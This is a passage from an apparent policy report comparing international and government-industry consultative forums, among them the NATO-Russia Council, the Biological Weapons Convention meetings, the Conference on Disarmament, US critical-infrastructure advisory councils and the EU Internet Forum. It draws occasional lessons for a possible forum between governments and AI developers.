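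Simon Lunn, who met officials from NATO's staff and national delegations in 2012 and 2013, observes in *The NATO–Russia Council* (2013) that many people saw the council as the natural place to address serious policy differences and explore cooperation. Its record was much better on exploring cooperation.

### Three crises and two endings

After Russia and Georgia went to war in August 2008, Russia's ambassador to NATO, Dmitry Rogozin, asked for an emergency meeting of the council, which any member could call under the Rome Declaration. He accused the United States of blocking it. NATO then suspended formal meetings and said that there would be "no business as usual" until Russia withdrew its troops, and Moscow halted cooperation with the alliance. *NATO-Russia Council*, from Johnson's Russia List, shows that little of this lasted. The council was meeting again by December 2009, although Russian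 troops had stayed in two breakaway regions of Georgia.

The break that began in 2014 was longer. On April 1, after Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine, NATO's foreign ministers ended all practical cooperation, both civilian and military. NATO (2014) announced at the same time that ambassadors could keep meeting, mainly to discuss Ukraine, which in effect left the council as a consultative body. It met that June and then not again until April 2016.

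NATO (2024) counts ten meetings from 2016 to 2019, all with Ukraine as the first agenda item. The members also discussed military activities and how to prevent accidents. After the April 2016 meeting, Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said that NATO and Russia still had "profound and persistent differences". The Russian ambassador, Alexander Grushko, said that it was better to talk than not to, according to AP's *NATO, Russia meeting fails to bridge differences*. He also told Russian television that the meeting proved the West had failed to isolate Russia, according to MEMRI, which translates foreign media. Because a member can use a meeting as propaganda, attendance is a poor measure of trust.

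Contacts thinned further in October 2021, when NATO expelled Russian diplomats and Russia suspended its mission to the alliance, telling NATO to contact the Russian ambassador in Belgium instead. Trenin (2021), then director of the Carnegie Moscow Center, thought the case for Russia's decision was compelling because the allies were willing to follow Washington's lead. If he was right, seating the allies as separate countries no longer made much difference to Russia.

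In December 2021, Russia proposed a treaty that would have stopped NATO's enlargement and kept the alliance's forces and weapons out of countries that had joined after 1997. The council met in Brussels on January 12, 2022, for the first time in more than two years, and NATO rejected the demands, according to The Moscow Times' *NATO-Russia Council* (2022). Grushko, by now a deputy foreign minister, said the two sides no longer had a positive agenda in common. Six weeks later, Russia invaded Ukraine. The meeting had made the disagreement clear to both sides, but Russia was already massing troops, and a better understanding of NATO's position did not stop the invasion.

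The council has not met since. On December 3, 2025, Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said NATO's secretary general had told ministers that the council no longer existed and that the Founding Act was no longer in effect, according to TASS's *NATO has decided to disband NATO-Russia Council, says Sikorski*. His ministry's published account of the meeting does not mention this. An emergency channel still exists, and in October 2026 Grushko said Russia and NATO used it when necessary, according to RIA Novosti's *В МИД заявили о востребованности канала связи Россия-НАТО* (2026).

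Jared Kushner, President Donald Trump's envoy, wants to use the NATO-Russia Council as a model for talks on postwar European security, according to UA.News' *Kushner Proposed a NATO-Russia Council Model*. He would hold these alongside ceasefire talks on Ukraine, but European officials want the ceasefire first.

### Power, goodwill or grievance

The new council's committees and national seats probably helped turn good intentions into projects after 2002, but they changed how members prepared and talked more than what they could decide. The old council could already make joint decisions on drug trafficking, air traffic and civil emergencies, and the members had started work on rescue at sea before the new council existed. Russian troops had served alongside NATO's in Bosnia since 1996, a year before there was any council. Still, most of the council's measurable results date from after the change,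 and members who must carry out what they agree on have a reason to agree on something specific, so the later projects may be some evidence for giving a forum decision power.

Improving relations explain the timing better. Putin restored contact in 2000 under the old rules, and cooperation against terrorism in 2001 led to the new ones. But cooperation did not depend entirely on good relations. The counter-narcotics project survived Putin's angry speech in Munich in 2007 against NATO's enlargement, and the helicopter fund began after the war in Georgia. The two sides may have kept working together out of habit, although a shared interest in a stable Afghanistan would also explain it.

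The members protected themselves by deciding only matters on which they expected to agree. A consensus rule allows this, and joint decisions under such a rule may be the only kind that governments will accept when they distrust each other. But these decisions do little about the causes of the distrust. NATO decided outside the council which new members to admit, as Russia did when it chose to use force. When those choices came into conflict in 2014, NATO ended the joint projects without needing Russia's consent.

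On a less favorable view, the promise of equality made matters worse. *International Security in Practice* (2010), by the political scientist Vincent Pouliot, describes how Russian officials expected to be treated as a great power, while NATO officials expected Russia to accept an order led by the alliance. Day-to-day diplomacy between them became normal, but they still disagreed over rank. Each time NATO enlarged or refused a meeting, Russian officials could point to the words "equal partners" in the Rome Declaration. A government that invited an AI developer to take part as an equal, while keeping the power to blacklist it, would risk similar resentment.

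This explanation has limits. The Founding Act had already promised an "equal partnership" in 1997, and Russia's anger over enlargement and Kosovo came before the second council. According to a recollection that NATO (2017) published, the enthusiasm of 2002 was more evident on NATO's side than on Russia's. The broken expectation probably added to Russian grievances and certainly gave officials a useful way to express them. But the treaty that Moscow proposed in December 2021 was mainly about NATO's members and forces. It would have kept the council for urgent consultations without giving it new powers.

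## The yearly meetings on biological weapons and the Conference on Disarmament

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have met in Geneva almost every year since 2003 to discuss how to carry out the treaty, usually without power to decide anything of substance. The Conference on Disarmament, also in Geneva, has a mandate to negotiate treaties but has not produced one since the nuclear test ban of 1996. Both forums work by consensus, as the NATO-Russia Council did, and all but three of the Conference's 65 members (Egypt, Israel and Syria) belong to the BWC. The BWC's members kept their meetings going partly by leaving out the subject they disagreed about most, which weakens the apparent case for forums that only talk.

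### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and forbids its members, now 189 countries, to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold a veto. In the 1990s the public learned that the Soviet Union had run a vast biological weapons program in breach of the treaty.

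Members then spent six and a half years negotiating a protocol under which governments would declare sites such as vaccine plants and accept routine inspections. The United States rejected the draft in summer 2001. Bansak's *Enhancing Compliance With an Evolving Treaty* reports that American officials thought the inspections would not catch violators and would burden biodefense research and the drug and biotechnology industries. They also thought some governments were using the talks for other purposes. Iran wanted to abolish the export controls of the Australia Group, an informal group of supplier countries, and Russia wanted lists of banned agents and quantities, which could have narrowed the ban.

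The BWC's members hold a review conference about every five years, and one met a few months after the rejection. The United States demanded an end to the negotiating group, other members refused, and the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, suspended the conference for a year. In November 2002 the members agreed to hold yearly meetings to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action" on five topics. The topics, which came largely from proposals by President George W. Bush, did not include compliance with the ban.

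### How one cycle worked

The member states set the agenda three years ahead: national laws and the security of dangerous germs in 2003, disease surveillance and the response to suspicious outbreaks in 2004, and codes of conduct for scientists in 2005. Each year, experts would meet for two weeks and write a factual report. The member states would then meet for a week and adopt any conclusions by consensus, for the next review conference to consider.

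Pearson (2003), in *BWC*, reports that the first expert meeting, in August 2003, drew 83 member states and more than 400 people, over 100 of them legal or scientific experts. They spent a week on legislation and a week on laboratories, including how to store and transport pathogens and how to vet the staff who handle them. Governments submitted 66 working papers, one of them 130 pages long. The meeting's report consisted of four pages on procedure, a list of documents and a 172-page annex of statements. Pearson found the annex hard to analyze because it didn't show which subtopic each statement belonged to.

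*The BWC Intersessional Process* (Kelle, 2011) recounts that in November of that year the member states agreed "on the value of" reviewing their laws, updating them where necessary and securing their pathogen collections, but no government was required to do so. The Acronym Institute warned in an early commentary that rules like these were ideal for anyone who wanted to block even modest progress. Members also strayed from the topic when something more important was coming up. In 2005, according to the Institute, only the United States kept strictly to codes of conduct, while most of the others used their general statements to discuss the future of the treaty.

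### What changed at home

The meetings gave governments a deadline for reviewing how they were carrying out the treaty. The European Union's *The Intersessional Programme of Work* (2006) reports that EU members surveyed their own laws for the 2003 meeting, and asked which ministries were responsible for the treaty and where the gaps were. The discussions that year also clarified the requirements for laboratory security, which the treaty's members had endorsed in general terms in 1991. In 2005 professional associations started debates about biological weapons among scientists. However, the EU was arguing for more meetings, and its paper gives more examples of surveys, workshops and offers of help than of laws that governments passed as a result.

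Bansak adds that some experts revised procedures or trained staff at home without recording that the meetings had prompted them to. This is plausible, but it makes the main benefit almost impossible to check. Counting new laws would not show the meetings' effect either, because in 2004 the Security Council separately required all countries to pass laws to keep biological weapons from terrorists. Many governments had still not acted by 2016, when American officials pointed out that a quarter of the BWC's members had no law against developing or producing biological weapons, and a third had none against possessing or transferring them (Mackby, 2017, *Disputes Mire BWC Review Conference*).

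Voluntary disclosure did not become common. As a confidence-building measure, members had promised to exchange yearly forms on their biodefense work, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. Horner and Meier report in *BWC Meeting Makes Incremental Changes* that by the end of 2011, after nine years of meetings, fewer than half of the 165 members did so.

The meetings were better at bringing in people from outside foreign ministries. The World Health Organization and its counterparts for food and animal health took part, and nongovernmental experts could address the delegates. Jean Pascal Zanders, an arms control researcher, dismissed the meetings as "occupational therapy" in 2005 but was more favorable by 2011. In his contribution to the debate that Kelle opened, he listed companies and research institutes among the new participants and thought they might point to a new way of preventing weapons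 work. Amelia Broodryk, a South African researcher, wrote in the same debate that the meetings covered the topics poorer countries cared about most, but that few scientists from those countries came, partly for lack of money.

Companies had no vote at these meetings and little to fear from them. The meetings only promoted good practice, whereas the protocol would have subjected company plants to inspection. The companies' attendance is therefore weak evidence that a forum can win the trust of firms whose trade secrets are at stake.

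### The attempts to let the meetings decide

The EU suggested in 2006 that the yearly meetings should be able to make decisions by consensus. Before the 2011 review conference, the United Kingdom's *Decision-making in a future BTWC intersessional work programme* (2011) set out how this could work. The yearly meeting would take "modest" decisions, such as adopting a standard format for declaring biodefense work, and leave "major" ones, such as requiring members to donate protective equipment, to the review conference. The British questioned why members who already agreed should have to wait up to five years for the next review conference, since the need for consensus would protect anyone who objected.

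Thomas Countryman, the American official in charge of nonproliferation, called the idea "a very modest innovation". But a Russian official told Horner and Meier that the new program was much like the old one, so its mandate should stay the same. The official added that only the review conference could delegate decisions, for a purpose everyone accepted. A Pakistani diplomat noted that the treaty does not mention yearly meetings. The conference left the meetings' powers unchanged, but made scientific developments, national laws and peaceful cooperation standing items on their yearly agenda.

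The dispute was also about verification. Russia wanted the meetings to discuss it, and its official described this as a nonbinding exchange of views that need not lead to anything. The Obama administration held that effective verification of the treaty was impossible and would not revive the protocol talks. So the governments keenest to let the meetings make decisions did not want to return to verification, while several that did want to return to it resisted giving the meetings new powers. Each side may have expected the other to use a small concession to get a larger one.

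The consensus rule also protected the majority less than the British paper implied. At the same conference, members considered adding two people to the treaty's three-person secretariat. According to Arms Control Law's *BTWC 8th RevCon Final Document* (2016), Spain, then in the middle of the euro crisis, blocked this in the last two hours even though the EU had agreed on it.

At the 2016 review conference, the United States again wanted members to make decisions between review conferences, and it wanted more focused work by experts. Iran refused to consider anything else unless members agreed to resume negotiations on verification. Its ambassador said that the yearly meetings had been an "interim recipe" after 2001 and were never supposed to replace the protocol. This was a fair point about their origin, but Mackby reports that some experts linked Iran's stance to the sanctions over its nuclear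 program.

The conference ended without a work program. A British minister told Parliament that the members would meet for up to five days in December 2017 to try to agree on one (Parallel Parliament, 2017). The expert meetings stopped for a year, until the members agreed that December to resume them from 2018. The attempt to strengthen the meetings had put the existing ones at risk, because the members had to renew the whole program by consensus and Iran could block it to get something else.

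### The working group since 2022

The next review conference, in late 2022, set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. Its seven topics include compliance and verification, which members had sidelined for more than two decades, according to *A Modular-Incremental Approach to Improving Compliance Verification With the Biological Weapons Convention* (Cropper, Rath and colleagues, 2023). The group can only recommend measures, and it does so by consensus. It is also supposed to work out two new mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and one to promote cooperation and assistance.

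By the end of the August 2026 session of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) working group, members had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The figure overstates how close they were, because any member can reopen an agreed paragraph until the group adopts the whole report. On the first day, delegations objected in the formal meeting to wording they had accepted in informal talks. The Brazilian chairman, Frederico Meyer, told them that they were all paid to find language everyone could accept.

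Most delegations broadly supported the draft, though Iran and Russia had objected at earlier sessions. In August, only the United States opposed donations from bodies that are not member states, a position that would exclude the EU. Importing countries wanted a way to challenge refusals of export licenses, and exporting countries wanted to keep those decisions to themselves, as they had in the protocol talks. Meyer set aside the questions of how far consensus should govern the new bodies and what the yearly meeting of states should be allowed to do. Members were still arguing about decision-making power fifteen years after the British proposal.

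Members settled the section on confidence-building measures after Iran and the United States had both asked for more time, and agreed on almost all the points that future talks on verification might cover. But as of early December 2026, the group had adopted no recommendations, and its last session was due to open on December 7. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could implode if members failed to agree.

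### A conference that has to agree on its own timetable

The Conference on Disarmament and the bodies that preceded it in Geneva negotiated the BWC, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but India blocked consensus on the final text in 1996, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, where a majority could adopt it.

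Members of the Conference on Disarmament have little trouble adopting the agenda. In 2026 it had the same headings as in earlier years, and its items include nuclear disarmament and an arms race in space. Members have more difficulty agreeing on the program of work, which says what they will do about each item, and in particular whether they will negotiate or only discuss it. They have to adopt a new program by consensus every year.

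Four subjects dominate the dispute. Western governments mostly want a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. Russia and China have given priority to weapons in space. Many non-aligned countries want talks on nuclear disarmament and on guarantees that nuclear powers will not attack countries without such weapons. Members often refuse to start on one subject unless their preferred subject gets similar treatment. In 2013, for example, Cuba said it would have preferred mandates to negotiate on all four, according to Reaching Critical Will's *A simplified programme of work*.

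Linking the four subjects can make talks much less likely to start. Suppose each of the 65 members is 99% likely to accept talks on any given subject, and that all these decisions are independent. The chance that all 65 accept a given subject is 0.99^65, or about 52%. The Conference would then have about a 95% chance of starting talks on at least one subject if it took the four separately, but only about a 7% chance of starting any if members insisted on all four together. Real objections are not independent, since the same few governments tend to object each year, but linkage still allows a government that dislikes one subject to block the other three.

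In May 2009 the members adopted a program that provided for negotiations on fissile material and discussions on the other three subjects. Pakistan then objected to the arrangements for carrying it out. A ban on new production would have left Pakistan with a smaller stock than India, its main rival. The program lapsed at the end of the year without any negotiations. Fihn's *The CD takes a decision!* reports that in 2013 the Conference set up an informal group to try to write another program.

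The members have since tried a more modest approach. In 2022 they acknowledged the "longstanding impasse" and set up five subsidiary bodies to discuss all the agenda items. Russia invaded Ukraine soon after the session began, and by September the members could not agree on how to describe the year's work. The report they adopted, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026), gives little more than the dates of the session, the countries that presided and the dates for 2023. In 2024 the members did not set up the subsidiary bodies again until June. The Conference on Disarmament (2025) reports that they renewed the bodies in January 2025, but that the coordinators got no further than consulting members on draft reports. The members must also agree by consensus on which outside countries may observe. In 2025, 32 asked to take part, and the members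 agreed to invite 16.

Marc Finaud, a former French diplomat at the Conference, blames nuclear-armed states for using consensus as a veto but values a forum that brings all nine of them together, according to Swissinfo's *Threat of nuclear war paralyses International Geneva*. Tahir Hussain Andrabi, the Pakistani official who took over the presidency in August 2026, blames the members rather than the rules. In APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026), he compares the Conference to a bus whose passengers cannot agree on a destination. Pakistan has an obvious interest in this view, but he is right that the Conference produced its treaties under essentially the same rules. Governments that lose patience can also negotiate elsewhere. In 2017 a large group negotiated a ban on nuclear weapons at the UN in New York, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

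### Good design or low stakes

Members of the biological weapons meetings settled the agenda for several years at once, which spared them the kind of agenda dispute that stopped the Chinese-American naval talks in 2020. The Conference on Disarmament has to agree on its agenda again every January. A forum on AI could copy the longer cycle, although a list of topics fixed for five years would soon be out of date.

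The ban on decisions is a less convincing explanation, because in both forums the subject under discussion mattered more than the formal powers. The Conference's subsidiary bodies only discuss, but members still fought over setting them up and reporting their discussions. Delegates may be guarded there because they see discussion as a step toward negotiation. The BWC's members behaved similarly when their meetings approached verification. In 2011 they could not agree even to a nonbinding exchange of views on it, and in 2016 they lost the work program because of the dispute.

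Poor relations between the great powers are also only part of the explanation. In 2022, during the war in Ukraine, the BWC's members put verification back on their agenda, three months after many of the same governments had failed to agree on a full annual report at the Conference on Disarmament. They probably found a working group with non-binding recommendations easier to accept than a negotiation. The working group has kept meeting since, despite its contentious agenda, which is better evidence for consultation than the quiet years from 2003 to 2010.

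The yearly meetings did little to reduce the suspicion that had made verification seem necessary. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, which the United States denied. Russia called a special consultative meeting under the treaty that September, but the members could not agree whether the accusation had any basis. After almost twenty years of talks on laboratory security, they still had no accepted way to find out.

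## Governments and companies at one table: American telecommunications and the EU Internet Forum

Governments in the forums described so far could rarely compel one another. A government consulting its own companies can regulate them, fine them or stop buying from them, but the companies own systems that the government cannot protect alone. The United States has consulted telephone companies about emergencies since 1982, mostly because it needed their help. The European Commission opened its Internet Forum in 2015 to get online platforms to remove terrorist propaganda, and less than six years later the EU adopted a law that lets officials order them to remove it.

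### Thirty executives and an operations center

For most of the twentieth century, an American official who needed telephone lines in an emergency could call AT&T, which ran most of the network. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies to settle an antitrust suit. The breakup took effect two years later and left officials to deal with many competing companies. NSTAC (2004) lists the breakup and the government's growing dependence on commercial networks among the reasons for its creation.

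President Ronald Reagan created the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) in September 1982. *Executive Order 12382* (1982) limits it to 30 members. They are senior executives, many of them chief executives, from telephone, software, aerospace and banking companies, and they advise the president but make no decisions. The original order put the committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act and would have ended it after three and a half months, but later presidents kept renewing it.

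The White House sets much of the agenda. In May 2021, for example, it asked for a study of how to make the internet more resilient, and the committee delivered three reports over the next 15 months.

The committee's best-known result is the National Coordinating Center, where company and government staff work together to restore communications after disasters and attacks. Reagan set it up in 1984. In one fact sheet, NSTAC describes the center as a direct result of its recommendation. In another, it says that industry and government had developed the idea together in 1982, and that Reagan's decision was based only partly on the committee's review. The second version is more believable, since officials facing the breakup of AT&T needed something like the center anyway.

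The second fact sheet also covers a later recommendation from start to finish. In 1996 the committee endorsed a plan for companies to report electronic break-ins to the center voluntarily. Two years later, President Bill Clinton called on each critical industry to set up a place to collect and share such warnings. The committee reported in 1999 that the center was already doing most of this work for telecommunications and recommended making the role official. The National Security Council agreed in 2000. Nobody stopped the process during those four years, perhaps because the last step mostly gave an existing operation a new title.

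By February 2008 the center served 44 companies and 24 government agencies. Only 13 of those companies had an executive on the committee, so most had joined without the prestige of advising the president.

The committee also led to the Network Security Information Exchanges, where company and government specialists meet every two months to discuss how attackers are getting into networks. This arrangement probably made the open-meeting rules less of a burden, since executives could give general advice in a committee subject to the Act while engineers discussed particular weaknesses elsewhere. The committee's records include 1983 correspondence from the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which shows that competition law was an early concern too.

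In a brochure for its fortieth anniversary, NSTAC (2023) describes itself as a proven model for building trust between industry and government. The brochure is not neutral, and some of its examples are weak. One listed success is a plan to make the internet safe by 2028, but the only evidence of its influence is that a think tank adopted parts of it. The center and the exchanges are better evidence, since companies kept sending people to them for decades though no law required it. But cooperation was also fairly easy in this case, because the government was a large customer, both sides wanted the telephones to work, and nobody proposed banning the companies' products.

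### Why companies wanted closed doors

In March 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended the idea to other industries by creating the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Private owners held about 85% of the country's critical infrastructure, such as power plants, pipelines and water systems, according to its founding notice, DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006). Companies in each sector ran their own coordinating council and chose its members. Through CIPAC, which had no authority to set policy, these councils met with matching councils of officials, including regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

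Companies had been reluctant to tell the department about their weaknesses. Under the open-meeting rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, they might have had to describe a vulnerable pipeline where an attacker or a competitor could listen. The Act also required too much notice for meetings during an attack, and many people thought that relying on its exceptions for closed sessions invited lawsuits. Even regular informal meetings with industry could count as an advisory committee, because the Act also covers working groups and similar bodies that an agency uses, as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within DHS points out (CISA, 2024).

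Congress had let the secretary of homeland security exempt committees from the Act. The department had avoided using that power out of respect for open government, and when it finally did so for CIPAC, it promised to announce meetings and publish agendas as far as security allowed. The exemption was narrower than people often assume. It did not shield records from freedom-of-information requests, as a former CISA official points out in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*. He also found that some sector councils had stagnant membership and that the quality of their advice was uneven.

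### What happened when the council closed

Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem abolished CIPAC and several other panels, including the AI Safety and Security Board, in March 2025. According to CyberScoop's *Trade groups worry information sharing will worsen without critical infrastructure panel*, she said the panels had served their purposes and were now unnecessary.

The closure offers a rare chance to see what the forum had been doing, because the companies and the hackers were the same as before. A few months later, Cybersecurity Dive interviewed 14 industry representatives from health care, water, energy and telecommunications. The oil and gas industry had canceled its spring meeting with the government and was withholding the findings of its cybersecurity groups until it regained CIPAC's protections. Telephone companies had frozen a project with the National Security Agency on attacks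 by foreign states, although Chinese hackers had recently broken into their networks. A joint task force on the security of technology supply chains had effectively shut down.

Some of the damage would have happened anyway, because the Trump administration was also cutting CISA's staff by about a third. Calls went unanswered because the staff who used to answer them had left. Most interviewees were anonymous and had a reason to describe the situation as dire, because they wanted the council back. Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC, the health industry's center for sharing threat information, gave his name and described only "a minor hit" to information sharing. The FBI was still exchanging information with hospitals, and a monthly classified briefing for industry continued.

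The oil and gas companies' decision is the clearest evidence that CIPAC itself mattered. Layoffs at CISA might explain why nobody read the companies' findings, but not why the companies refused to hand them over until they had legal protection. In terms of the stag hunt, CIPAC reduced the harm of misplaced trust, and some companies stopped cooperating when it was gone. Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025) likewise reported that companies had long feared that sharing intelligence would draw regulators' scrutiny, and that CIPAC had eased this fear.

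The gap lasted almost 16 months. In April 2026, Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026) reported from a congressional hearing that the promised replacement still had not appeared. DHS established it on July 1 as the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. It adds regional and cross-industry councils, and it runs for two years at a time.

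Accounts differ on whether companies have their old protection back. The think tank FDD writes in *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) that they do, while Smart Cities Dive reports that the new system lacks CIPAC's protection from liability. They seem to mean different kinds of protection. The notice quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* exempts the new councils from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. That exemption does not protect a company from lawsuits or regulators over what it reveals, but neither did the one CIPAC received in 2006. Executives who believe they have lost such protection may still withhold information.

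The larger change is that the director of CISA now approves members and can remove them, whereas industries used to pick their own representatives. FDD thinks this could let the agency assemble the right people faster. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* raises the concern that it could weaken the independence that made the old councils good places for frank discussion. It also notes that the founding notice omits many of the old charter's rules on governance, ethics and records. An executive who needs the director's approval to keep a seat has a reason not to embarrass the agency. It is too early to tell whether the new councils will be less independent.

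The government and companies have meanwhile found other ways to talk. Starks (2026) reports in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* that CISA has chosen about 100 especially important companies to approach about their security. T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response* reports that nearly 50 companies from six sectors have joined an alliance of their own, partly because of new threats from AI.

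### The EU Internet Forum

The EU Internet Forum began in July 2015, when officials of the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, met companies including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter to discuss making terrorist material harder to find, according to EDRi's *EU Commission*. The Commission formally launched the forum on December 3, three weeks after attackers killed 130 people in Paris. The Commission's *EU Internet Forum* (2015) lists interior ministers, senior company representatives and Europol, the EU's police agency, among the members.

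The forum relied on referrals, which were requests to remove content. A unit at Europol looked for terrorist videos and posts and reported them to the platform. The platform checked them against its own terms of service and could refuse to remove them. By December 2016 Europol had referred nearly 20,000 items to more than 50 platforms, according to the European Commission's *EU Internet Forum*.

That month the companies presented their own plan for a shared database. When one of them removed a terrorist video, it would add the video's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that the others could recognize copies without exchanging the video itself. Each company would decide under its own rules whether to remove any copies it found. A prototype existed by March 2017, according to European Sources Online's *EU Internet Forum* (2017). In June, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded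 the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which later ran the database.

The EU's national leaders had called that same month for better automatic detection, with legislation "if necessary", according to the European Commission's *Wednesday 6 December 2017* (2017). At the forum's December meeting, YouTube reported removing more than 150,000 videos since June. Facebook said that once it knew of an item, it removed 83% of later copies within an hour of upload. The Commission was nevertheless still considering whether it needed further measures, according to its *Fighting Terrorism Online*, which also gives both figures.

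In March 2018 the Commission recommended that platforms remove terrorist content within an hour of a referral, and in September it proposed a binding law. The forum could not require companies to take part. The Commission later explained in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) that the voluntary work had produced results, but that too few platforms took part and national procedures differed too much.

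The forum kept meeting while the EU's institutions negotiated the law. In October 2019 it adopted a protocol for stopping the spread of material during a crisis, according to IRIS Merlin's *EU Internet Forum adopts “Crisis Protocol” to prevent viral spread*. The protocol followed the March massacre at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the gunman streamed live on Facebook.

### One hour to comply

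The EU adopted the law in April 2021, and it took effect on June 7, 2022. A designated national authority can order any platform offering services in the EU to remove a piece of terrorist content within one hour. Platforms can face penalties of up to 4% of their turnover for systematic breaches, according to the Council of the EU. In *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed*, Albus describes the law as the first binding EU law on how platforms moderate illegal content.

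Spain issued the first two orders in April 2023, one for a far-right document on Telegram and the other for an Islamic State video on the Internet Archive. Both items were gone within an hour. That October, after Hamas attacked Israel, German police asked platforms to remove propaganda from Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. When the platforms did not act, the police sent 27 orders over nine days, and the platforms blocked access to the material by the deadline. Because the material was the same, this is the most direct comparison available between a request and an order.

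The overall removal figures are much harder to compare. The table's first row comes from a 2017 Commission announcement that Ernst questioned in the European Parliament in *EU Internet Forum and content removal* (2017). The other rows come from the Commission's 2024 report, The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* and heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026).

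| What officials sent | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Europol referrals to companies in the forum | Up to March 2017 | 90% removed |
| Removal orders | Up to the end of 2023 | At least 349 sent, and 10 missed the one-hour deadline |
| Removal orders | As of April 2025 | 92% led to removal |
| German removal orders | 2025 | 99.2% carried out |

On these figures, the law seems to have added little to the 90% that platforms removed voluntarily, though the 90% applies only to companies that had chosen to join the forum. Officials often send an order because a platform has ignored a request, and most of the early German orders went to Telegram, which EDRi did not name among the forum's first participants. The figures also do not show how much terrorist material remained online, since the removal rate could be high even if officials found only a small part of what was there.

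Governments have also used the law unevenly. German police issued 249 of the first 349 removal orders, and Irish police issued only one in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

### What the prospect of a law did

The timing suggests that the threat of legislation helped push the companies to act. They founded their counter-terrorism forum in the same month that national leaders raised the possibility of a law, and they reported large removal figures to the Commission while it was openly considering one. But they had announced the shared database half a year earlier, and they also had commercial reasons to act, since several large advertisers had left YouTube in early 2017 after finding their advertisements next to extremist videos. The threat probably sped up work the biggest companies had already begun. It had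 little effect on platforms that had no reputation to protect or did not expect EU regulation to reach them.

The evidence for the law's effect is better once it existed. The Commission reports that platforms responded more readily to voluntary referrals after June 2022, although the law did not change the rules on referrals. The Commission gives no figures for this, but German police issued 482 removal orders in 2024 and 245 in 2025, and Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) attributes the fall to platforms removing more material at the first request. The police usually send a request before issuing an order, so a platform that receives a request now knows that an order may follow.

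This differs from what Crawford and Sobel's model would suggest for a forum about dangerous AI models, where companies may tell officials less if the officials have more power. The European officials could see the video for themselves and needed the platform only to remove it, and a removal order doesn't require the platform to be candid. A government that wants a developer to explain an unreleased model's flaws is closer to the position of the American officials who needed to hear about vulnerable pipelines.

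The law may even have made platforms less willing to talk. In 2024 the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 62 people about how the law worked in practice. Officials and outside experts spoke freely, but some important platforms refused to take part. They may have feared that honest answers would reach a regulator, or they may have been too busy.

The threat of a law seems to have improved the talks more than they improved the law itself. The final text left voluntary referrals available alongside orders, a choice the forum's experience supported. But platform staff and others with moderation experience told the agency that the law's definition of terrorist content was hard to apply to online material, and that technical experts could have helped to write it. When the Commission proposed the law, it had already spent three years meeting companies that employed such experts.

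Other practical problems remained. The law requires authorities to send a copy of an order at the same time to the country where the company is based, but the Spanish authorities could not do this with Meta because it accepted orders only through a web form. Small platforms had little part in the early meetings. A survey of 48 European hosting companies, completed in 2023, found that many hardly knew about the law and had nobody on duty at night to meet a one-hour deadline. The survey was carried out by one of three projects that the Commission had chosen to fund in 2022 to help small platforms comply.

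The most visible improvement came from public debate. UN human rights experts warned that the 2018 proposal could cover speech that was not criminal, and lawmakers tied the definition more closely to existing criminal law. Anyone could read and object to the proposal, unlike the discussions between officials and companies in the forum.

### Asking for what one cannot order

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, objected to the forum from the start. Its director, Joe McNamee, complained in EDRi's *European Internet Forum* that the forum had no democratic legitimacy, accountability or process of review. EDRi thought the Commission was trying to use bad publicity to pressure the companies into doing what it wanted. Officials could then get speech removed without showing a court that it was illegal, and the companies would appear to have acted on their own. Cornelia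 Ernst, a left-wing German member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how much of the material Europol referred had been illegal.

EDRi also asked for the forum's documents and complained to the European Ombudsman when the Commission withheld some of them. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry, according to Statewatch's *EU Commission under investigation for EU Internet Forum documents*.

The Commission can point out that a referral formally leaves the decision to the platform, whose terms of service already banned terrorist content. But a platform has an obvious reason to agree when a minister mentions legislation, and the German figures suggest that this reason has become stronger since the law took effect.

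Officials in the EU still seek most removals through referrals, the channel that EDRi objected to, rather than through orders under the law, whose published rules and right of appeal would seem to answer the critics. Between July 2023 and October 2026, they sent almost 190,000 referrals and only about 3,400 orders. FRA found no case by the end of 2024 in which a platform or a user had gone to court to challenge a decision under the law. This may be because the authorities send orders only in clear cases, as several of them told the agency. But a user whose post is removed after a referral may never learn that the police were involved.

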